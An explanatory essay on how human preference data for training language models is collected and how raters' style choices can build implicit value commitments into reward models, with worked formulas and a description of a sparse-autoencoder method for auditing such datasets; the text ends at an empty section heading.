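# How raters' style preferences carry values into AI preference data

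## How preference data are collected and used to train models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, begin by learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. This pretraining gives a model knowledge and fluency but does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further, partly on preference datasets. A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more candidate answers and a record of which one a rater preferred. A rater is anyone who compares answers, whether a paid crowdworker, a volunteer or an ordinary user.

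People can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert points out in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a course lecture. This is one reason developers collect comparisons, which are also most useful when a question has no single correct answer. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't determine which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. So developers rely most on raters for the questions on which raters' tastes and values can differ most.

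### One comparison, from prompt to label

Suppose a user with aging parents nearby is offered a better-paid job in another city and asks a chatbot whether to take it. Answer A is a bulleted list that covers salary, promotion and the cost of living, and ends by telling the user to think about what they want from the next ten years. Answer B is two paragraphs of prose that ask how much help the parents need now and who else could give it, and suggest talking to them before deciding anything.

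A rater reads two responses to a prompt, A and B, and chooses A. The dataset then records the prompt, both responses and which one the rater chose. The rater may have found A's bullets easier to read, or may think adults should put their own careers first, but the label is the same in either case.

Some interfaces also record how strongly a rater prefers one answer over another. Raters for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), could mark the strength of their preference. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a moderate liking for bullet points counted as much as a firm objection to a falsehood. According to Lambert, almost everyone now trains on pairs that, like these, are labeled only as chosen and rejected.

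### From labels to a trained model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using a sequence of steps that later work has largely kept. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors write example answers and training makes the model more likely to produce them. For the job question, a contractor would write one good reply for the model to imitate. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

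The comparisons come in with the reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r is an answer's reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If Answer A has a reward of 2 and Answer B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. To get more pairs from each sitting, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at once; a ranking of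 nine yields 36 pairs.

The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers in place of the raters, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI ran this stage on 31,000 customer prompts without any human labels. Anything the reward model learned from the raters' choices, including patterns nobody intended it to learn, therefore affects the chatbot's answers to questions the raters never saw.

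Without a constraint, PPO would push the chatbot toward whatever scores highest, including odd text that the reward model scores unreliably. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot strays from the starting model, which is normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The penalty also keeps the answers varied. A setting called beta (β) controls the penalty's strength.

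The size of β matters a good deal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the best possible result of such training. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e raised to the power of reward divided by β, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model was equally likely to give Answer A or Answer B, then with β at 1 the trained model would favor A by 2.7 to 1, the same 73 percent as among the raters. With β at 0.1, it would favor A by about 22,000 to 1. Real training may not reach this optimum, but a low β can turn a majority taste among raters into something close to a fixed habit in the model.

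Rafailov and colleagues then turn the equation around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + c$$

In this version, π(y) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to answer y, and the denominator is the probability under the starting model. The term c depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, leaving a formula with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to train the chatbot directly on the pairs. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the changes are largest for pairs that the chatbot currently ranks the wrong way round. PPO and DPO are both forms of preference optimization, which is training that makes chosen answers more likely than rejected ones.

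### The public datasets

Companies rarely release their preference data, and Lambert notes that contracts with data vendors often restrict its release. Outside researchers rely mostly on a few public collections.

- HH-RLHF holds more than 160,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers judged answers from Anthropic's early models.
- LMArena, which opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now goes by Arena, is a website whose visitors vote between two unnamed models; Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how the votes produce a ranking, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at over 3 million.
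- PRISM, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, links 8,011 conversations with 21 models to survey profiles of the 1,500 people who held them.
- Community Alignment, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has 233,319 comparisons from raters in five countries, two thirds of them in languages other than English.
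- Stanford Human Preferences contains 385,000 preferences between comments that people wrote on Reddit, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it.
- UltraFeedback, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, covers about 64,000 prompts, and its labels come from OpenAI's model GPT-4 instead of people.

### Where choices enter

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in making a preference dataset: supplying a prompt, generating candidate answers, and having a person or model label them. People make decisions at each step, usually based on cost or convenience.

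The prompts determine which topics the data can cover. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers wrote prompts on any topic they liked. OpenAI relied mainly on requests that customers typed into its online test page, and 46 percent of those in the reward model's data asked the model to generate text. Cui and colleagues took their prompts from six existing datasets. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues wanted disagreement, so they asked each participant for two conversations about something important to them, two about something controversial where they live, and two about anything. The question about the job and the parents could easily appear in PRISM but might never appear in a collection that consists mostly of requests for emails and summaries.

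Language models usually write the candidate answers, which limit what a rater can choose. On LMArena, the platform picks the two models (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). In PRISM, up to four different models answered the opening prompt, and they were instructed to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. After that, both answers came from the model the participant had rated highest, and Kirk and colleagues found those pairs more alike in style and content.

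Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model hardly ever produces the religious reply, the dataset will contain no comparison between the two, and adding more raters will not supply one. They therefore prompted a model for deliberately diverse answers when building the Community Alignment dataset.

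The labels depend on who judges and what they have been told. Ouyang and colleagues screened about 40 contractors and gave them detailed instructions. The contractors were to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models. Anthropic's researchers largely let HH-RLHF's crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, but told them that lying isn't helpful. PRISM's participants got no guidelines on what makes a good answer. LMArena's visitors choose among four options (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learn the models' names only after voting.

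Stanford Human Preferences inferred preferences from Reddit votes, without labelers. It treated a later comment as preferred if it had outscored an earlier one, which had had more time to collect votes. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. People also influenced these labels, through the written guide that GPT-4 followed. According to Lambert, outsiders normally never see the comparable instructions that a large AI lab and its vendor agree on. OpenAI published InstructGPT's instructions and later deleted them.

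### Human comparisons in 2026

Labels from AI systems are far cheaper than labels from people. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human-labeled example cost about 1.30 dollars, while one that AI models both wrote and labeled cost one to two cents. They trained three small open models on each kind of data at equal cost. The AI-made data did at least as well at every budget tested for both kinds, up to 1,000 dollars. On helpfulness, human data did better only when the researchers spent 13,000 dollars on it, and only for two of the three models. On summarization, it never caught up. Another AI system judged the results, but it agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

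Leading developers still use human comparisons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training data, and Google (2026) lists them again in a July summary of Gemini's training data. Anthropic says it aimed to train Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to behave in line with Claude's constitution, a written statement of values. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training. Yet Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from the same year, has a section on crowd workers.

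Outsiders can't easily judge how much of a finished chatbot's behavior comes from human choices, because companies keep their training practices private. Human votes are still commercially valuable for testing models. Lambert reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling comparison tests to companies.

### Style, emphasis, framing and value

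Answers A and B differ in style, topic emphasis and framing. Style is an answer's format, length, tone, register, hedging and directness. For example, A uses bullets while B uses paragraphs. Topic emphasis is which considerations an answer mentions and dwells on. A emphasizes salary, and B emphasizes the parents' need for help. Framing is how an answer defines the question. A treats the move as a personal career decision, while B treats it as something a family works out together.

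Finally, a value is a position on what matters. Answer A leans toward putting one's own ambitions first and answer B toward duty to one's parents, though neither states this as a principle. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use immigration to distinguish value questions from factual ones. Whether a country should stop immigration calls for a judgment about what matters, whereas the current rate can be looked up. They infer a model's values from its stances, that is, whether its answers support a position, oppose it or stay neutral.

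These categories overlap in real data. One feature Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment is presenting the answer as dependent on the user's preferences and circumstances. This could be read as hedging, which is style, or as framing the question as personal.

Movva and colleagues also distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the answers in a pair, so that labels could show whether raters like it. If both answers in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the labels can't show which values raters prefer. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which answer raters chose. If bulleted answers beat prose answers of the same length 60 percent of the time over thousands of pairs, bullets are an expressed preference, even if the raters were responding to something else, such as more concrete advice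 that happened to come in bullets. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the raters' choices.

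## When a preference about style carries a value

Raters who prefer answers that treat a move away from aging parents as a career decision may reveal a good deal about what they think matters in life, perhaps without noticing. Preferring bullets because they are easy to skim reveals almost nothing about this.

A style preference is harmless when the preferred response gives the same considerations the same weight and is just easier to take in. Lambert gives an example that comes close in *Beyond "Just Style"*, a textbook appendix. Two versions of the open model Tülu 3 answered a question about how models learn from human feedback. The version trained only with supervised fine-tuning wrote four paragraphs of prose, while the version also trained with DPO wrote numbered and bulleted lists under bold headings. Lambert judges the information similar, and a reader could easily prefer the lists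 just because things are easier to find in them.

Even these two versions differ in content. Both list challenges for the method, such as the cost of collecting feedback and its inconsistency, but only the bulleted version includes safety and misuse. A rater who chose the bulleted version for its layout would also have chosen the answer that covers safety.

A style preference can involve more than readability in four ways. A style rule can itself be a norm. Emphasis can determine which considerations count. A style can coincide with a value in the answers available to raters. And a model can infer from a style what kind of speaker it should be.

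### Style rules that are norms

Some rules about writing style also affect how people are treated. Suppose a developer tells raters to prefer neutral answers to personal questions. On the job question, a neutral answer lays out the user's ambitions and the parents' needs without ranking them. Someone who thinks the choice belongs to the user alone would consider this good manners, while someone who thinks children owe their parents care would say it leaves out the main thing an adviser should say. The instruction is about tone, but a rater who follows it favors the first view over the second.

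A request for a professional tone can also carry a value. If raters hear one dialect as professional and another as careless, they will mark down answers in the second even when the advice is identical. Whoever wrote the instruction may have been thinking only of slang and typos.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a much more general version of this idea in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), a collection of essays on philosophy and fiction. Nussbaum argues that some ethical views can't be stated completely in ordinary philosophical prose, and that a view that puts particular people and situations ahead of general rules needs the forms of literature. The main example is Henry James, whose late novels are full of long, tentative, indirect sentences. On Nussbaum's reading, those sentences convey how hard it is to see another person's situation correctly, so the hesitancy itself expresses a value.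 Academic prose expresses a different value, and Mannies, in *A Hermeneutical Approach to Style*, quotes Nussbaum's complaint that professional philosophy favors "emotional reticence" and "leads everyone to write like everyone else."

A text's style can even contradict its content. In a 1983 passage reproduced in The Floating Library's blog post *Refusing to make any simplifying theoretical statements*, Nussbaum, paraphrasing the philosopher Cora Diamond, argues that a text can imply by its style that human complexity is reducible while its content denies this. A chatbot does something similar when it tells the user that leaving one's parents is deeply complicated and then deals with it in five one-line bullets.

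Readers who agree that style expresses values can still disagree about which value a particular style expresses. Maitzen (2006), in *Martha Nussbaum and the Moral Life of Middlemarch*, endorses Nussbaum's theory that every aspect of style "expresses a sense of life and of value," but disagrees with her about Henry James, whose prose Nussbaum finds humane and egalitarian. Maitzen finds it elitist, because it baffles most readers, and morally inert, because it never arrives at a judgment. She recommends George Eliot's *Middlemarch* instead, whose confident narrator openly interprets what people do. Raters can disagree about a chatbot's hedged answer in the same way, since one may take it for humility and another for evasion. If raters prefer hedged answers, the labels record that preference but not what the raters took the hedging to mean.

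In *Literature and Ethical Theory*, Nussbaum (2003) also limits her claim to certain works rather than novels in general. She calls these works "non-neutral" because they incline readers toward some ethical theories. A 200-word chatbot reply has far less room to do that than James's *The Golden Bowl*. Her argument applies to preference data mainly where a rule about tone is also a rule about conduct, as a rule requiring neutrality is.

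### Emphasis that settles what counts

Goodman (1975), in *The Status of Style*, finds many faults in the familiar formula that subject is what someone says and style is how they say it. Two historians of the same period might write equally plain sentences, one about military conflicts and the other about social changes. Goodman counts this difference in what they say as a difference in style, as marked as any difference in wording, because each has a characteristic way of writing about the larger subject, the period. Answers A and B are likewise two ways of writing about one job offer.

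Communication researchers call this framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral evaluation or remedy. Answer A states no opinion, but it frames the problem as whether the job is worth the move and the remedy as the user working out what they want. Entman adds that omissions may matter as much as inclusions. Nothing in Answer A denies that the parents need help, so a fact-checker would pass it, but the user could read it without thinking about them.

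Emphasis can have a large effect on opinion. Entman cites 1991 survey research by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock in which a majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when a question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

The best-known demonstration of framing keeps the facts constant and changes only the description. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. Another group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first program 400 people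 would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses, and that the wording determines which they think about.

Tversky and Kahneman report that when American shops considered charging more for credit-card purchases, the card industry's representatives asked that the price difference be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. The prices would have been the same, but customers mind losing a discount less than paying a surcharge.

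The students each saw a single frame, whereas a rater sees two answers, and Answer A may look one-sided beside Answer B. But if both answers share a frame, as can easily happen when one model writes both, comparing them won't help the rater notice it. Tversky and Kahneman note that people are normally unaware of alternative frames and of how these might change their preferences. Entman cautions, however, that a frame's presence in a text doesn't guarantee that it influences readers.

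### Styles that accompany a value

Bullets don't inherently favor individualism, but they can become associated with it in a model's answers. Suppose the model that writes the candidate answers learned to use bullets mostly from career-advice columns and to write prose mostly from letters and essays. Its bulleted answers will then tend to treat problems as the user's own, while its prose answers will more often bring in family and neighbors. Raters who prefer bullets because they are easier to read will also keep choosing the individual framing.

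These raters could truthfully say they have no view on individualism. Bullets and individual framing are connected only in the sample of answers, and a developer could remove the connection by generating bulleted answers that discuss the family and pairing them with prose answers that don't. Without such pairs, individual framing is what Movva and colleagues call an expressed preference, but no analysis of the labels can separate it from the preference for bullets.

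### Styles that suggest a speaker

Readers form a picture of an author from the way a text sounds. Victorian critics did this openly, calling prose "manly," "delicate" or "sincere," words that apply equally well to a person, as Sussman describes in *Stylistic Virtue and Victorian Fiction*. Nussbaum's *Reading for Life* (1989) discusses the critic Wayne Booth's comparison of reading to friendship, in which readers may take on some of an author's outlook as they might a friend's. Goodman links style to the author in a less moral way, treating style as a kind of signature made up of the features that help a reader tell who produced a work, when and where.

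Language models learn such signatures too, because guessing who is writing helps them predict the next word. If the blunt writers in the pretraining text tend to hold certain views, training a model to be blunt might also make it more likely to express those views.

Suppose, for example, that half the authors in the pretraining text put personal goals first and half put family first. If 80 percent of the first group write bluntly but only 40 percent of the second group do, then two thirds of all blunt authors put personal goals first. A model that has learned only to sound blunt, and that draws its opinions from those of blunt authors, would side with personal goals about 67 percent of the time instead of 50.

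Balanced preference data might not prevent this. Even if blunt answers appeared equally often on both sides of every question in the dataset, the model could still apply what it learned in pretraining to questions the dataset doesn't cover. Training experiments could test whether models do this.

### Three objections

One might object that form can always be separated from content, so a rater who judges the form isn't judging the content. Goodman's essay discusses an old dispute about this. The critic Graham Hough doubted that there are different ways of saying the same thing, since each seems to say something different. E. D. Hirsch defended the view that two expressions can have the same meaning. Goodman thinks that no two terms mean exactly the same, but that style and content are still distinct as long as one can vary without a corresponding change in the other. He adds that there are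 often very different ways of saying nearly the same thing.

The objection therefore holds for many preferences. A developer can turn Answer A's bullets into paragraphs, keep every consideration, and see whether raters still choose it. Emphasis can't be tested this way, because giving the parents' needs as much space as the salary would change the content of the answer. Where a style merely accompanies a value, the two are easy to separate, but someone has to do it, because a model trained on pairs in which bullets and individual framing always occur together gets no evidence that one can occur without the other.

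Raters may also mark an answer down because it includes something irrelevant, rather than because of the value it expresses. Someone who asks for a packing list for Lisbon and gets a paragraph about emissions from flying has reason to be annoyed, whatever they think about climate change. Irrelevance is often the right explanation, so anyone who finds that a topic makes raters less likely to prefer an answer should check for it first.

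But judgments of relevance depend partly on what people think matters. Entman describes American news coverage of the prewar debate over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for options such as negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the coverage offered only two choices, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. Criticism that went beyond these options was not newsworthy by the ordinary standards of journalism, so a reporter could leave it out in good faith. A rater who thinks the parents are irrelevant because the user asked about a job is also judging relevance honestly, but that judgment depends on a view of what a job decision involves.

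Relevance also varies from person to person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would prefer other content. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave out information that poorer students rely on to see how they can afford college, even if the richer users have nothing against them.

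Another objection is that saying someone "smuggled" a value into a dataset implies an intention that usually nobody had. Raters wanted readable answers, developers wanted satisfied users, and some raters may have no opinion on the question at stake.

This is a good reason to avoid the word. A more accurate term is implicit value commitment, which means that the data systematically reward one side of a question about what matters, though no instruction or document says so. The definition doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. Goodman rejects the idea that style requires a conscious choice among alternatives, and Entman allows that people make framing judgments unconsciously. Intention matters when assigning blame, but it doesn't change how the labels affect a model.

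The requirement that the reward be systematic excludes one rater's odd choice and tastes that cancel out across raters. A lack of intention also doesn't excuse everything. Tversky and Kahneman write that when framing influences how people experience the consequences of a choice, adopting a frame "is an ethically significant act." A developer who has measured a pattern and trains on it anyway can't call it accidental.

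### Learning a value that no rater holds

A few small models with invented numbers show how these effects could arise in training. They all use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the difference between two responses' rewards equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other (the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities).

Suppose raters care only whether an answer is a list. Being a list adds 1 to an answer's reward, so lists beat prose 73 percent of the time. Every list in the data also frames the problem as individual, and no prose answer does. A simple reward model has one weight for each feature and adds them up:

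$$r = w_{\text{list}} \cdot \text{list} + w_{\text{ind}} \cdot \text{individual}$$

Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. Because the two features always appear together, the data determine only the sum of the weights:

$$w_{\text{list}} + w_{\text{ind}} = 1$$

Weights of 1 and 0 fit the data perfectly and match what raters care about, but 0 and 1 fit equally well, and so do 3 and −2. More data of the same kind won't distinguish between them, so the result depends on the training method. Many methods tend toward the minimum-norm solution, the one in which the squares of the weights have the smallest sum, which here is 0.5 for each feature. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model in small steps, reaches this solution if both weights start at zero. The features are always present or absent together, so each step changes both weights equally until they add up to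 1.

When this model scores two prose answers that differ only in framing, it gives the individual one an extra 0.5, even though raters would split evenly between them. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the individual framing wins about 62 percent of new pairs. With β at 0.1, preference optimization could turn that 0.5 advantage into odds of about 148 to 1 in favor of individual framing.

The even split of credit assumes that both features are equally prominent in the model's internal representation. If framing is represented twice as strongly as layout, the minimum-norm solution gives framing 80 percent of the credit, and responses with that framing win 69 percent of new pairs. A real reward model is a large neural network that starts with features from pretraining, so the split is hard to predict, and lists might get nearly all the credit. Adding pairs that compare prose with lists that lack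 individual framing would settle the question. If the lists still win 73 percent of the time, the only weights that fit are 1 for lists and 0 for framing.

### Turning irrelevance into aversion

Reasonable judgments about relevance can also produce a value that raters don't hold. Take sustainability, which appears in a real case from the dataset audits. Suppose it is irrelevant to 90 percent of prompts and relevant to the other 10 percent, and that raters compare two answers that differ only in whether they mention it. If the log-odds of choosing the answer that mentions it are −1 when the topic is irrelevant and +1 when it is relevant, raters choose that answer 27 percent of the time on the first group of prompts and 73 percent of the time on the second.

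A reward model that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart learns only the average:

$$0.9 \times 0.269 + 0.1 \times 0.731 \approx 0.315$$

The model therefore picks answers that include the topic 31.5 percent of the time on every prompt, including those where raters would pick them 73 percent of the time. It has learned from the raters' dislike of digressions to give a lower score to any answer that includes the topic. With β at 0.1, preference optimization could favor leaving the topic out by about 2,300 to 1, even when it is directly relevant to the question.

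An overall accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. If this model always scores the answer without the topic higher, it matches 68.5 percent of the raters' choices. A model that identified relevance perfectly would match only 73.1 percent, because the raters' choices are partly random.

Real reward models read the prompt, so they can learn when a topic is relevant. They would probably do well on a question that mentions sustainability. It is harder to recognize that sustainability matters when nothing obvious in the prompt signals it, as in a question about which heating system to buy. Suppose a model recognizes half of the relevant prompts and treats them correctly. On the other half, it still applies the average preference across all the prompts it doesn't recognize as relevant, so it picks answers that mention the topic only 29 percent of the time.

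### When the majority loses

Even when the features are easy to separate, the labels may not reflect what most raters prefer. Suppose 70 percent of raters mildly prefer Answer A, with its emphasis on the career, and choose it with probability 0.6. The other 30 percent strongly prefer Answer B and choose it with probability 0.95. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, B's share of the choices is

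$$0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.565$$

B wins 56.5 percent of the comparisons, although seven in ten raters lean toward A. The reward model scores B higher. With β at 0.1, preference optimization could favor B by about 14 to 1.

The minority's consistency doesn't necessarily mean that it cares more, though some people would welcome this result for that reason. The majority may have chosen A only 60 percent of the time because they read quickly, or because A's advantages were harder to spot. If they had chosen A every time, B's share would have been just 28.5 percent.

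### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain in general terms what a reward model learns when raters differ. They define hidden context as anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, which standard they apply or what day it is. In their theory, a rater in a given context always chooses the answer that has higher utility for them, and ties split evenly. The theory therefore also attributes the majority's wavering between A and B to hidden context. Something unrecorded leads them to choose B four times in ten.

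Their central theorem is that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers, and p(a,b) is the probability that a rater chooses a over b, averaged over all hidden contexts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random from the whole set, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. With only two answers, the one that wins more comparisons has the higher Borda count, which is why B ranks higher in the example with the 70 percent majority.

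With three answers, the winner can depend on which other answers are in the set. Suppose A advises taking the job, B advises talking to the parents first, and C advises turning the job down. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer beats the others.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
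| A: take the job | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: talk first | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C: turn it down | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, but B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. Without C, A would have had the highest reward. The choice of candidate answers can thus determine which of two values a model favors, even when nobody ranks the added answer first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would win. Paid crowdworkers probably have little motive to do this, but an organized group on a public voting site might.

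The reward may not even reflect how much good an answer does on average, as the Pell Grant example shows. Suppose 80 percent of students are high-income and lose 1 unit of utility when they have to read about the grant, while the other 20 percent are low-income and gain 10. Mentioning the grant gains 1.2 units on average, so the chatbot should do it, but answers that mention it lose 80 percent of the comparisons. If the low-income students gain only 1 unit, mentioning the grant loses 0.6 units on average and the chatbot should leave it out, yet the comparison results are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it gets.

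Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's utility. Tastes in layout may come close to meeting this condition if people differ a little about every format. The condition fails when an answer matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest, as the grant does. Ranking by average utility is also risky, because it could give great influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

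HH-RLHF is a real case of hidden context. Some of its raters judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on all the comparisons gets no information about which standard applied to each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 percent of the prompts, compared with 52.4 percent for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1 percent for one trained on both.

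Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. When answers were judged by the low end of the range, the best of these models scored the harmful answer higher for 13.4 percent of the prompts. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. A wide range indicates that something unrecorded affected the choices, but it could be a difference in values, instructions or attention. The researchers therefore encourage developers to examine the answers where hidden context seems to have had a large effect.

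## Methods that find what raters reward

The traditional way to study a preference dataset is to list some features, such as politeness, humor or bullet points, and test whether each one predicts the labels. This misses anything that isn't on the list, such as mentions of thrift shops, which few developers would think to count. A reward model can pick up features nobody thought of, but it returns only a number, which doesn't explain why one answer scored higher. Several research groups have therefore written software that produces the list of features from the data.

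Movva and colleagues' method has three steps. The first two identify the ways in which the answers in a pair tend to differ, which are the dataset's measurable preferences. The third estimates which of those differences predict raters' choices, and these are the dataset's expressed preferences.

### From two answers to a few features

For example, a user in Community Alignment asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The rater chose an answer that recommended a classic black tuxedo with a white shirt and a bow tie over one that put sustainability first and suggested renting or thrift shopping.

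The software first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per answer. The order of the answers is random, so suppose the sustainability answer is A and the tuxedo answer is B. The software subtracts one embedding from the other:

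$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

Because both answers are about formal clothes, much of what they share cancels out. The difference mostly reflects renting, thrift and the environment, but it is still 1,536 numbers that a person can't interpret.

A sparse autoencoder makes the difference readable. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few reusable parts. Here it learns 32 directions, one per feature, and gives each pair a value for each feature. Leaving out constants, it approximates the difference as

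$$e_\Delta \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j d_j$$

where d is a feature's direction and z is its value for this pair. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while allowing an average of only about four nonzero values per pair. This limit pushes the network toward differences that recur across many pairs, such as lists versus prose, because it can't afford to spend a feature on each pair's peculiarities.

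A positive value means A has more of the feature, a negative value means B does, and zero means the feature doesn't distinguish them. The outfit pair would get a large positive value for sustainability. Standard sparse autoencoders don't allow negative values, and when Movva and colleagues tried one, it learned many features twice, once for each answer.

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models use sparse autoencoders with tens of thousands of features, but Movva and colleagues found that using more than 32 mostly added near-duplicates and didn't improve predictions of raters' choices. Still, 32 features can miss narrow topics. On Community Alignment, a version with 128 features produced 72 distinct, reliably named ones, compared with 24 from the standard 32-feature version. An auditor looking for a value that comes up only occasionally might prefer the larger version despite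 the duplicates.

### Naming the features and measuring their effects

At this point a feature is only a direction in the embedding. To name it, the software gives GPT-5 five pairs with large values for the feature and asks what distinguishes the answers. Besides the outfit pair, these might include a pair where a beginner asks for help building a website and one answer starts with the environmental impact of web hosting. The name for this feature was "emphasizes environmental sustainability and eco-friendly options."

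The software generates five candidate names from different sets of examples and tests each on 300 other pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, reads the name and marks which answer fits it better, with +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. A name's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values:

$$\text{fidelity}_j = \text{corr}_i\,(z_{ij},\, a_{ij})$$

Here i runs over the pairs, and a is GPT-5 mini's mark. The software keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity and drops the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant after a correction for testing many features. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test. When Movva and colleagues replaced the sparse autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, only 4.9 passed.

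However, with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough for significance. The average fidelity was 0.33, and a name with that correlation accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in its feature's values. Movva and colleagues therefore treat the names as a starting point and advise users to read pairs across the whole range of values.

The third step brings in the labels. For each named feature, a logistic regression estimates how the feature relates to the probability that raters chose A:

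$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta)$$

The coefficient β is the feature's effect, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Raters often prefer longer answers, so without the length term, features that merely track length would appear to matter.

To get a win-rate effect, the software fits the regression again using only the sign of the feature's value, coded as 1 if A has more of the feature and 0 if B does. It leaves out pairs where the value is zero and averages the difference between the two predictions:

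$$\Delta_{\text{win}} = \text{average of } \left[\sigma(\alpha + \beta_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma \ell_\Delta)\right]$$

The effect is thus the difference between an answer's win rate when it has the feature and its win rate when the other answer has it. Because the order of the answers is random, an effect of +20 points means that answers with the feature beat equally long answers without it about 60 percent of the time, rather than 70 percent. The sustainability feature's effect was −34 points, so answers that emphasized sustainability won about a third of the time.

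### How much the features explain

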